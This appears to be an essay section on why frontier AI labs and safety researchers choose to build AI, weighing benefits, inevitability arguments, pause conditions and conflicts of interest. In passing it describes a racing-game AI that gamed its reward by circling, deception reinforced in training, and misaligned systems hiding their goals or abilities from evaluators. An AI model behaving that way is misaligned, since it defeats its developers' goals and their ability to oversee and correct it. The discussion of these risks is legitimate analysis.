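Anthropic was more definite about when AI development should stop. It described three kinds of scenario, according to how hard safety turns out to be:

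- optimistic: existing methods are already largely enough, and Anthropic's work mostly brings the benefits sooner
- intermediate: catastrophe is possible, but a large research effort can prevent it
- pessimistic: nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic said that if the evidence pointed to a pessimistic scenario, it would "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a nearly pessimistic scenario, the world might put its efforts into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. Anthropic said it should always act as though it might be in one of these scenarios until it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

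This is the clearest statement of a reason to halt in any of the lab texts discussed here. But Anthropic also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, so the evidence could arrive too late to be useful. The halt would also depend on the world's institutions, and Anthropic's role would be to persuade them.

Anthropic planned to commit to developing its own models past certain capability levels only if it could meet safety standards. It later weakened its promise to delay dangerous models, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, an anonymous summary that cites Axios. Anthropic would now hold such a model back "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This resembles the kind of pause Bostrom finds relatively attractive, in which the leader uses some of its lead to take precautions. But the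 promise would not make Anthropic stop when a rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

### A wiser civilization

Benefits are much more prominent in Claude's constitution, published in 2026. Askell and Carlsmith write that many copies of Claude working autonomously might "compress decades of scientific progress into just a few years". They hope Claude will help defeat ancient diseases, solve mental health crises and lift billions out of poverty.

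The two texts differ because they have different purposes, not because Anthropic discovered the benefits between 2023 and 2026. The company wrote the earlier text to explain a research program, whereas Askell and Carlsmith are explaining to an AI model why it should be helpful. They tell Claude that being too cautious is as real a risk as being harmful. That statement is consistent both with a strong desire for cures and with a company's interest in selling its product.

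In a passage about Claude's welfare, Anthropic says that a wiser and more coordinated civilization would approach AI with more caution and pay more careful attention to whether AI systems matter morally. The company then apologizes to Claude for any unnecessary harm it may be suffering, in case Claude is the kind of being that can be harmed.

In the passage, Askell and Carlsmith mainly admit that Anthropic works under bad conditions: competition, limited time and resources, and immature science. They say Anthropic still takes "full responsibility", which matters because it could otherwise blame almost any compromise on its rivals.

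A recruit can infer from this passage and the 2023 sentence about centuries that she can think the whole industry is moving too fast and still belong at Anthropic. Neither text commits the company to slowing down.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic usually states its mission as ensuring that the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI", which a company could in principle pursue without building AI. Its legal purpose, however, includes building AI. In the 2021 certificate of incorporation, which Willison (2026) found, Anthropic commits to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Later versions change the aim to humanity's long-term benefit.

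In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explains that its corporate purpose gives its board "legal latitude" to weigh wider effects alongside stockholders' financial interests, for example when deciding whether to release a system. This allows the board to put safety first but doesn't require it to, so the decision depends on how careful the board is.

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a firm must submit before selling shares to the American public. In it, the company warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

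In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found the filing's warning brief. By his account, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whether or not other labs do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That plan is one of the things most likely to shorten the AI transition, which Anthropic once said it might prefer to last centuries.

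However, the filing isn't necessarily more honest than the constitution, because Anthropic tailors what it says to recruits, investors and the public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company in the filing, so it played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

### Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

Google DeepMind's mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. The company does not present this as something it does only because others will. Its 2025 paper on technical AGI safety sorts the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. The researchers expect AGI to bring transformative benefits and do not discuss whether it should be built.

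Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their launch statement, they describe safe superintelligence as the company's only goal and only product. They call building it the most important technical problem of the time, but don't mention any benefits it would bring. They plan to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety stays ahead. Taken literally, this means capability work would have to wait whenever safety fell behind, but they don't say how to tell when that has happened.

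| Text | Benefits it mentions | Why build | When to slow or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter (2018) | Benefits for all, none specified | AGI that benefits everyone is the goal | Stop competing if a careful rival is close to AGI |
| Altman, principles (2026) | New science, prosperity, flourishing | AI is good to have, and many people should have it | Possible periods of solving problems jointly before going on |
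| Anthropic, Core Views (2023) | Few | AI is probably coming, and safety research needs frontier models | Halt if safety proves unsolvable or nearly so |
| Askell and Carlsmith, constitution (2026) | Cures, mental health, science, less poverty | Large benefits, and AI may be coming regardless | No condition for the company |
| Google DeepMind, mission | Benefits for humanity, none specified | Building AI is the mission | None in the mission |
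| Safe Superintelligence, launch statement (2024) | None | Building it is the most important technical problem | Safety must stay ahead, with no test for this |

### Changing the mission

Critics say that labs rewrite their missions to suit their business needs. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* says the 2026 principles also serve to justify OpenAI's business decisions, and notes that OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course under the principle of adaptability. For example, Altman writes that OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power, despite its relatively small revenue, because it believes in "universal prosperity".

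He answers the broader charge by saying that nobody can plan for something as unpredictable as AI without being willing to change their mind. His example is GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI hesitated to release. He says the worry turned out to be misplaced, but it led the company to its strategy of releasing models step by step so that society can adapt. He adds that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny".

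Haas distinguishes causal beliefs from principled ones. OpenAI learned something from GPT-2 about what happens when it releases a model, and a company ought to revise causal beliefs like that. It is harder to say what OpenAI could have learned about AI that would justify dropping its promise to work free of any need for financial return. The best answer is that frontier models turned out to cost far more than a nonprofit could raise, which is also a causal belief and may be correct. But a mission offers little protection against financial pressure if the company abandons it when funds are short.

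Anthropic faces a similar criticism. In *Anthropic*, his published notes on the company's Core Views, the researcher Matuschak complained that the company never discusses the incentives of its founders, funders or employees, all of whom would face strong pressure to speed up. He also asked why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. Anthropic answers that question with the "race to the top", its idea that a careful company's success leads competitors to adopt safer practices. Its main answer on incentives is its legal structure, which includes a trust meant to keep the company to its mission, but Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

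It therefore matters what employees were told when they joined and what they think they agreed to. Safe Superintelligence's launch statement is also a job advertisement, and the other texts help people decide where to work too. An employee who joined OpenAI because of the Charter can quote the assist clause to her managers and ask what became of it. The phrase "benefits all of humanity" is much less useful to her, because managers could defend almost any decision as good for humanity in the long run.

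Mission statements and founding documents don't show what an individual researcher believes. Claude's constitution acknowledges feedback from more than 30 Anthropic employees and from outsiders such as Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, but it doesn't say which of them agreed with the result. Employees may also want things that their company's mission leaves out. The missions of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't promise to slow down, yet in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for the means to do so.

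## What safety researchers at the labs write about their own reasons

Several people who work on AI safety have explained under their own names why they work at a frontier lab. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written the most, and he puts the benefits first. Some of his colleagues give quite different reasons, and one thinks new medicines and faster growth cannot currently justify the risk of building superintelligence.

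### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei sees safety work as a way to get the benefits of AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that he concentrates on the risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a very good future. He was replying to a common impression that he is a pessimist, which comes from how much he talks about risk.

The essay is about the years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. He repeated his definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a companion essay about the dangers. A powerful AI system:

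- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering
- can do anything a person can do through a computer, such as sending messages or directing a laboratory experiment
- can work alone on one task for days or weeks
- can run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He doesn't expect it to transform the world within days, because once intelligence is plentiful, progress will depend on whatever is still scarce, just as an air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In biology, cells take days to grow and animal experiments take months. Good data are hard to get, and the parts of a living body affect each other so much that it is difficult to change just one.

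Amodei expects powerful AI to speed up biology enormously, because he thinks a small number of discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are new ways to measure living things or alter them precisely, and researchers make about one such discovery a year. He guesses that powerful AI could raise that rate at least tenfold. At ten times the usual rate, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

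He has three main reasons for thinking more intelligence would produce more of these discoveries. The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come much sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Finally, most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI systems could work on many at once.

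The first reason is weaker than it looks because scientists who have already made one big discovery also get more money and better students. Amodei partly answers this by saying that many successful projects began small, with few people expecting much of them.

Amodei doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because researchers would still have to repeat experiments and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Clinical trials worry him less. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so detecting any effect takes a huge study. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. Bostrom gave trials as a reason to doubt that weaker AI would reduce death rates quickly, and Amodei's argument answers that doubt only if the AI can design very effective drugs.

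Biology is the first of five areas in which he expects benefits, and he is less confident about the later ones:

- **Biology and physical health:** AI could help people defeat most diseases and perhaps live much longer.
- **Neuroscience and mental health:** The same argument applies, so he expects cures or much better treatments for most mental illness.
- **Economic development and poverty:** Corruption and weak institutions limit what intelligence can do. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and he would consider it a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched only rich countries.
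- **Peace and governance:** He sees no strong reason to think AI naturally favors democracy, since it also helps governments with propaganda and surveillance.
- **Work and meaning:** He finds this the hardest area to predict, but thinks people get meaning mostly from relationships and not from being the best at a job.

In the fourth area, he argues that a coalition of democracies should develop powerful AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their adversaries. So even in his essay on the benefits, he wants speed partly because of what other countries might do.

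In 2024, Amodei wrote that all this might happen within 7 to 12 years if powerful AI came soon, which meant between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which is the same period (Amodei, 2026). He hasn't pushed his forecast back, but it is far too early to know whether it is right.

### Amodei's reasons for building AI

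In the autumn of 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In November, Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he trained as a biologist to find treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected him and his family. He moved to AI in 2014 because he believed it would eventually be the best way to speed up that work.

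If this account is accurate, he wanted the benefits of AI before there was any race between today's labs, which strongly suggests that he would want it built even if nobody else were building it. He was writing twelve years later as the head of a company that was preparing to sell shares, and he may have made his history neater than it was. But he did have the research career he describes, and his 2024 essay mentions protein data he collected during it.

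He also gives the inevitability reason, writing in September that if careful companies don't build the technology, humanity will either lose the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. In the same essay he asked the industry to slow down, which might give safety research an extra year or two. By his own forecast, that delay would bring some cures too late for people who are ill now, so he evidently thinks some risks are too great to take for faster cures.

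Amodei calls the question of whether to work in AI at all "haunting". His answer rests on the belief that people's choices can change how dangerous AI is. In Part 2 he rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice", in which building AI carries a set probability of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards. The risk of losing control of it depends on how carefully a company trains it, how well researchers can see what it is doing, and whether the company will hold it back if something looks wrong.

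In Bostrom's models, the risk can also fall, but through time spent on safety research. Amodei puts more weight on who builds the AI. On his view, a careful lab is much more valuable, which also makes it easier for him to justify running one.

Amodei believes careful building can work partly because he rejects an argument made by many people who predict catastrophe. In their view, an AI trained on a wide range of tasks will learn that power helps with almost all of them, and will therefore seek power everywhere. Amodei thinks this wrongly assumes that an AI pursues one goal single-mindedly. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from the human writing they are trained on.

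He accepts a weaker version of the worry. Training produces strange, unintended behavior, and some of it could be persistent and destructive. For example, a model might conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. He thinks the odds are good if people act "decisively and carefully".

### The race to the top

One careful company can't make the world safe if several careless ones are building the same technology. In Part 2, Amodei explains how his solution, the race to the top, is supposed to work. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and the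 public can use its risk reports to judge the whole industry.

He stresses that the race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He admits "a real tension" because Anthropic has more influence on its competitors when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks the idea would still work, though less powerfully, for a company that wasn't leading. He says Anthropic has made mistakes but that its record supports the strategy. He also says it has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

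Amodei's evidence for the race to the top comes mostly from his own experience with recruits, and the mechanism probably works better for some practices than for others. A rival can start publishing risk reports to attract staff and lose little, but if it holds back its best model for six months it could lose its customers, and few recruits are valuable enough to make up for that. The race to the top is therefore likely to spread precautions that do little harm to a company's business but unlikely to produce a slowdown, which may be why Amodei now wants governments to help manage the pace.

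He still considers a halt or pause infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe people could not build it safely, "we would stop".

The promise matters because it means that neither the prospect of cures nor competition from rivals would be reason enough to continue. One would hope to hear it from someone driven by his values. But Amodei gives no test for when it would apply, and a company would have to notice the danger first. Häggström, who also criticized Bostrom's paper, cites a podcast in which Amodei said that if a country of geniuses existed in a datacenter, "we would know it". Häggström replies that a misaligned system might hide its goals or abilities, and that current models already show early signs of the awareness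 needed to do so.

### A different kind of optimist

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls himself a technological optimist. In a speech he published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), he defined optimists as people who expect that AGI is possible, will be powerful and confusing, and may arrive soon, and pessimists as people who think it is impossible. A person could therefore be an optimist in Clark's sense without looking forward to cures, and could even be horrified by the prospect of AGI.

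Clark says he came to this view reluctantly. He was a technology journalist before he joined OpenAI, and he watched AI systems become much more capable, year after year, as companies gave them more computing power. He recalls phoning Amodei early in the morning or late at night to say he was worried that Amodei kept being right. He is optimistic that people can align AI but says success isn't certain.

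Clark says he is also "deeply afraid." One of his examples is a boat in a racing game that he and Amodei wrote about at OpenAI in 2016. The AI steering the boat was supposed to win the race, but it got points for hitting certain targets, so it drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, and never finished. He thinks today's language models have the same basic problem. They are also beginning to help write the software for their successors.

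In the speech, he mentions no diseases and says almost nothing about prosperity. He mostly discusses how people should respond to a technology that he thinks will keep improving as long as companies pay for it. That is closer to the inevitability reason than to Amodei's hopes, but one speech to a conference of people who worry about AI isn't enough to show what he would want if no rival existed. He mainly asks companies to listen to the public and publish more of what they know, because he thinks the rest of the world deserves "a vote over this".

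### Building because others will

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, makes the fullest argument from inevitability. People who think it is wrong to work at a frontier lab often assume that every company would like to slow down and keeps going only because the others do. Karnofsky told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that if this were true, joining the race would be like littering, a small contribution to a harm everyone would prefer to avoid.

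He thinks the assumption is false because too many people in the industry don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. If Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire more of the people who want to be at the frontier. Even if everyone in the world who shares his fears left AI development at once, he expects that progress would slow only slightly. He would like things to move more slowly, but thinks such an exit would be a bad trade because the remaining companies would be less careful.

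Karnofsky describes three things a competitive lab can do for safety that would be harder for an outsider. It can invent precautions cheap enough for other companies to adopt, use its reputation to make them compete on responsibility, and tell the world what the most powerful models are like. He borrows the first idea from animal welfare. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy asked food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, which was cheap for the companies and helped many hens. He says people who work this way have to be content with making a situation better when they can't make it good. He thinks getting the risk from AI really low will take government rules that bind every company.

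His case for Anthropic doesn't depend on AI curing diseases. He told Wiblin that he favors developing almost every technology quickly, but that AI is one of the exceptions, and he rated humanity's handling of it close to zero out of ten. He would presumably be relieved if everyone slowed down.

Karnofsky's factual claim was easier to defend in 2025, before the employees' statement of July 2026 showed that the wish to slow down is more common than he had suggested. But his claim was about the people who decide how fast a company goes, and employees' signatures are only weak evidence of what executives and investors want. If the people in charge do want to slow down, a lab that races is contributing to the problem after all.

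Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, announced in 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He later co-wrote Claude's constitution with Askell. In the announcement, he put the probability that advanced AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and said Anthropic itself had a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He knew of no plan, at Anthropic or anywhere else, that would reduce the danger to a level a prudent civilization would accept.

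Carlsmith does not believe that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk of developing it. He thinks only the likelihood that someone else will build it anyway could justify trying. The benefits probably don't justify the risk, he thinks, even for a selfish person who cares only about the near future, because a delay of at least a few years would make the technology safer in time for most people alive today to benefit. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay can be months or years, depending on the starting risk and the speed of safety research. The two may disagree more about how dangerous AI is and how fast safety research can go than about what matters.

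If there were no rivals, Carlsmith wouldn't want anyone to build superintelligence yet. He would still want people to build it one day, because he thinks humanity can't come near its full potential without advanced AI or something equally capable. His view on timing is close to that of the researchers who favor restraint, although he helps make one of the world's most capable models.

One safety researcher joined Anthropic because he thought the good it was unusually likely to do outweighed the harm it did by speeding up the race. The company can study dangerous behavior in the best models, show other companies what good practice looks like, and support regulation or a pause. He was unsure of this, and he distrusted any version of the argument that relied on Anthropic crippling its own business. He also thought a safety researcher could rightly work at a company that wasn't good for the world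 overall. In his view, it matters most whether the researcher's own work does good, and some safety researchers seemed to him to be doing good at companies he thought worse.

He also did not think that people worried about AI should spend all their time trying to restrain it. Most plans for a pause are meant to allow time for safety research, which somebody has to do. He thought Anthropic might at some point have reason to drop out of the race unilaterally, and wished he were more confident that it would do so when it should.

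### Safety staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is much less pessimistic about AI than Carlsmith. In an interview recorded in December 2025, *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, he said that catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to deserve a great deal of work but probably won't happen.

One of his reasons concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers train an AI by rewarding it for good results. He said they might accidentally reward deception, but the tasks will last a week or a month at most, so the system would learn to grab rewards within that time, which doesn't require taking over the world. It might still carry the habit over to longer tasks. He also expects researchers to see many of the problems early enough to work on them. He takes little comfort from how well today's models behave, because they aren't yet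 clever enough to cause the problems that first worried him.

Wiblin passed on a listener's question about why Shah doesn't work for a slowdown instead. Shah said the main obstacle to a global pause is that people don't agree that AI would take over. In his view, if good evidence showed that the next, larger model would be dangerous, a pause would be much easier to achieve, and if it didn't, a pause would be unnecessary. At the time, he thought the next step was safe.

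Shah gives a practical reason for being at a lab. He told Wiblin that company safety teams are probably "the biggest force" in making AI systems safe on a technical level. He doesn't argue in that conversation that the world needs AI for its cures, or that careful people must build it before careless ones do. Someone who believes the danger is small for now has less need of either argument.

In *Switching to AI Safety* (2024), Alex Irpan gives personal reasons for moving to Google DeepMind's safety team after eight years on robotics at Google. He wanted a change, was curious whether he could succeed in another field, and found the problem of making AI agents choose good actions very interesting. He writes that he shouldn't need to talk about his impact on the world to justify the move.

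Irpan was also worried about AI. He worked through questions such as how likely an advanced AI is to seek power and how likely it would be to succeed, and estimated a 2 percent chance that AI will "wreck everything". He considered that a good reason to work on safety, though Aaronson said he might accept a risk of up to 2 percent in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions.

He used to believe that releasing AI products to customers for low-stakes uses was the best thing for alignment, because it would provide more data from situations where mistakes weren't too dangerous. After ChatGPT came out, he wished there had been more safety research. He now thinks companies are good at solving problems that stand in the way of profit, but will happily avoid hard problems if they can make money without solving them. Like Shah, he gives reasons to make AI safer but hardly any to build it.

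OpenAI's staff have written shorter accounts. Miles Brundage, who advised the company's leaders on how ready they and the world were for AGI, called the job essentially his dream job when he left. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that about 12 years earlier he had decided to devote his life to something close to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. This was before OpenAI existed, so the company can't have given him the idea. But a person can want AGI to benefit everyone either because she wants AGI built or because she thinks it is coming, and his statement doesn't show which reason mattered more to him.

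Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected strongly in 2019 to any future commercialization of AI. Achiam (2023) recalled that he had been extremely concerned about how the incentives would affect the company and the safety of AGI. By 2023 he was defending Altman's record on safety as far from perfect but much better than the likely alternatives, and he disclosed that he stood to gain financially from OpenAI's success. He may have changed his mind because he learned how a commercial lab works from the inside, but the incentives he had warned about could also have influenced him, perhaps without his noticing.

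### Health care without superintelligence

The hope for better health can also lead researchers to work outside the frontier labs. Andrew Critch is a research scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and runs the company HealthcareAgents, according to MATS's *Andrew Critch*. Patients can hire the company, which uses AI to collect their medical records, research a question about their health and prepare them for a doctor's appointment, as he explained in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*.

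In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch estimated an 85 percent chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI. He attributed 35 percentage points to people losing control of one of the first AGI systems and the other 50 to a slower process he calls industrial dehumanization. In this process, companies automate one industry after another until the economy can run without people, and that economy then uses up the resources or pollutes the environment that people need to live. He argued that solving alignment wouldn't prevent this, because some of the AI systems' owners might not mind. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he suspected that between 1 and 10 percent of AI developers would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals.

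He wants to protect industries that serve people and are of no use to machines, such as health care, farming and education. If these industries are rich and powerful, they will have a commercial interest in keeping humans alive. He favors health care most, partly because he cares about it for its own sake. He wrote that even if humanity fails to save itself, he would find it rewarding to help people with their health in the meantime.

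Like Amodei, Critch wants AI to improve medicine, but he wants this done with the AI systems that already exist. He thinks these systems can do a huge amount of good, and that the more people achieve with them, the less tempting it will be to take unnecessary risks with superintelligence. He wants governments to allow a wide range of uses for AI but strictly forbid fully automated AI research.

Whether Critch or Amodei has the better plan for sick people depends largely on how much present-day AI can do. If it can help with paperwork and advice but cannot find cures for cancer or Alzheimer's disease, many of the patients Amodei hopes to cure would die under Critch's plan. If ordinary AI and human scientists can find most of the cures within a few decades, Amodei's plan would mean taking a large risk to get them somewhat sooner.

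Some people outside the labs are motivated by AI's potential benefits even more strongly than Amodei seems to be. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum says in *I don’t feel emotionally motivated to work on AI safety* that other causes used to be a distraction, but that each of the world's problems now adds to their motivation because an aligned superintelligence could solve all of them. The writer also says that safety work doesn't demand much self-sacrifice, since AGI would help or harm everybody, including the people who work on it.

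### How a job can shape its own reasons

Critics often call safety researchers at the labs insincere or confused. Irpan compares that charge to a nuclear weapon, because nobody can disprove it on the spot. The critic can call any reply insincere or confused too. He thinks only people's later actions can settle the matter, and that most people he talks to about safety are either genuine or confused.

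A job can shape even a sincere person's reasons for doing it. According to a friend, one former OpenAI employee had thought hard about whether the work was good for alignment and decided it was. A few months after quitting, they were aghast at concerns they had previously dismissed.

A reader asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable accepting shares in Anthropic when part of his job would be to judge whether Claude was safe enough to train further or release. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. Shares might bias an employee's judgment of what is safe. They might also give an employee with clear judgment a reason to do the wrong thing, especially if the right thing were to drop out of the AI race.

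He said that refusing the shares would remove much of the problem, but he decided to accept them for now. He could give some of the money away, but he also wanted it for his own security, for freedom in his later career, to help his family and perhaps to raise children. He planned to keep thinking about it and to give the shares up if he changed his mind. His openness about these personal motives makes the rest of what he wrote somewhat easier to believe.

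Another Anthropic employee replied that he had never noticed his shares affecting him when he argued for things that would cost the company money. A reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted this as a reasonable worry, but thought he was under much more pressure from his friends, his secure and prestigious job, his wish not to hurt anyone's feelings, and other such things. If he is right, giving up shares would remove only a small part of the bias. The same pressures affect people at organizations that campaign against AI.

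Karnofsky's conflict of interest is larger still, because he is married to Anthropic's president. He told Wiblin that nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked, and that this was one reason he joined the company. Shah said that outside evaluators could avoid biases that affect people inside companies, and recommended giving evaluators a good deal of access.

Readers can test these accounts by looking for statements that go against the interests of the writers' employers. Amodei's forecast that AI will cure most diseases is also good publicity for a company that sells AI. Carlsmith's statement that his new employer might help cause human extinction is harder to explain as marketing, though many people suspect companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Carlsmith also published his main views on AI before he joined, so readers can check whether those views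 change now that he owns shares.

Häggström accuses Amodei of motivated reasoning, which he thinks intelligence does little to prevent. He suspects that Amodei wants to press ahead with AI more for glory and ambition than for money. His main evidence is the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, where Amodei writes that humanity tends to find the strength it needs at the last minute and adds, "We have no time to lose." Häggström thinks Amodei is casting himself as a superhero in this passage.

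That is a lot to conclude from one paragraph, particularly one that praises other people's courage. Häggström was also writing before Amodei called for a slowdown, and someone who wanted to go at full speed would have been unlikely to call for one. Häggström's complaint about Amodei's argument is stronger. Amodei dismisses some of the most worrying predictions about AI partly because the people making them don't build AI systems every day. Häggström writes that if working in a lab has taught Amodei why those predictions are wrong, he should explain exactly what he has learned.

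Häggström also fears that Amodei might launch a superintelligence without asking everyone else. In September, Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. Häggström goes further and asks for the consent of a majority of people worldwide, which would let the public refuse superintelligence altogether.

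## Defensive acceleration as a programme for building

Critch wants people to make full use of today's AI while governments forbid the riskiest AI research. Vitalik Buterin takes a similar approach to technology in general. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people ahead of those that endanger them, which he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc.

In his essays, Buterin describes in detail what someone who is eager for new technology and afraid of superintelligence might want to build first. He co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and is not a safety researcher at a frontier lab, so his essays aren't evidence of how many such researchers agree with him.

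Bostrom proposed much the same rule in 2002 and called it differential technological development. He thought people probably couldn't prevent a profitable technology forever, but could influence the order in which technologies arrive. A society that has a vaccine before anyone can make the virus is much safer than one that gets them in the opposite order.

Buterin returned to the idea after Andreessen published his manifesto in October 2023. Andreessen called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for markets to build it, and rejected what he saw as an ideology of stagnation. The e/acc movement, with a similar message, was growing at the time. A month later, Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023), which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen. He agreed with the accelerationists about most technologies, but he thought that direction mattered as well as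 speed and that profit-maximizing companies would not choose the right direction on their own.

### Why AI is the exception

Buterin begins with the harm done by delaying technology. A chart of life expectancy over the past century shows dips for the two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine outweigh each of them. He thinks American drug regulators are far too cautious, because people notice the 20 patients who die in a trial and overlook the 200,000 who die waiting for a treatment. He thinks even an end to aging is possible if biotechnology advances as much in the next 75 years as computers did in the last 75. He writes that he departs from open enthusiasm for progress "with a heavy heart".

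He also thinks progress needs steering. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of public funding and deliberate effort by engineers worried about the climate.

Buterin compares the rise of AI with humans overtaking monkeys. People who call AI "just another technology" compare it with the printing press or the telephone, whose critics turned out to be wrong. Buterin fears that a superintelligence would seek resources and safety whatever its final goal was, and might kill everyone to secure them. He thinks even a friendly one might leave people with nothing important to do. When he asked people for a fictional future with superintelligence that they would want to live in, the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, but he concluded that the humans in them are little more than pets.

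Buterin therefore agrees with Bostrom's recent paper that delay kills people, but he does not calculate how much risk the benefits justify. Two of his fears would remain even if nobody died. A life-expectancy model misses them because it scores a person kept as a comfortable pet the same as a free person who lives equally long.

### Defense without a ruler

His other fear about AI is a permanent dictatorship. A ruler with robot soldiers wouldn't have to persuade anyone to fight. In 2023 OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he worried that similar technology would let 500 officials, or a board of five, control a country.

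This makes Buterin suspicious of many plans for AI safety. One proposal was for a multinational consortium that alone could build the most advanced AI, and he thought it would naturally turn into a small world government. He ran nine polls on social media asking whether people would rather see one group monopolize advanced AI or see everyone wait ten years. Most respondents chose the delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder already tend to dislike central control, so the polls are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

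Buterin instead proposes making attack harder and defense easier. When people can easily protect themselves, they have less need for a powerful protector, so he thinks freer forms of government do better. His example is Switzerland, where the mountains helped a loosely governed country survive among aggressive neighbors. He expects constant danger where attack is easy, until someone strong takes charge.

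Buterin prefers building protections to punishing harmful projects partly because of an experiment that went badly. Ethereum users were voting with small donations on which projects should share a pool of money, and some disliked the winners. He suggested letting people pay to reduce a project's share, and many users hated it. He concluded that groups find it much easier to reward good things together than to agree on what to punish.

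He divides defensive technology into four kinds:

- **Physical defense on a large scale:** mainly infrastructure that keeps working in a war or disaster, since he expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war
- **Biological defense:** clean air, rapid tests, vaccines and early detection of epidemics
- **Cyber defense:** secure phones and software, and cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else
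- **Information defense:** tools that help people recognize scams and falsehoods, such as Community Notes, which adds a correction to a social media post when users who usually disagree both find it helpful.

The last two differ in how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Almost everyone agrees that someone who empties a stranger's account is a thief, but people often disagree about what counts as misinformation.

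Blockchains feature heavily in his account of cyber defense, and he helped create one of the largest. He may sincerely believe they protect people, but he also benefits if others believe it.

### Filtered air and early warning

Biological defense is the clearest example of how several modest protections can add up. An epidemic dies out when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that people stop in two months. Heavy air filtering has already slowed the virus, and 60 percent of people follow simple advice to wear a mask if a pocket air tester detects the virus and to stay home after a positive test.

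The numbers in this example are illustrative, apart from the 60 percent. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters in buildings halve that to 1.5. The epidemic would still grow. If the 60 percent who follow the advice then cause 70 percent fewer infections, the average falls by another 42 percent, to 0.87, and the epidemic shrinks. Without the filters, the same advice would lower the average only to 1.74, and the epidemic would keep growing.

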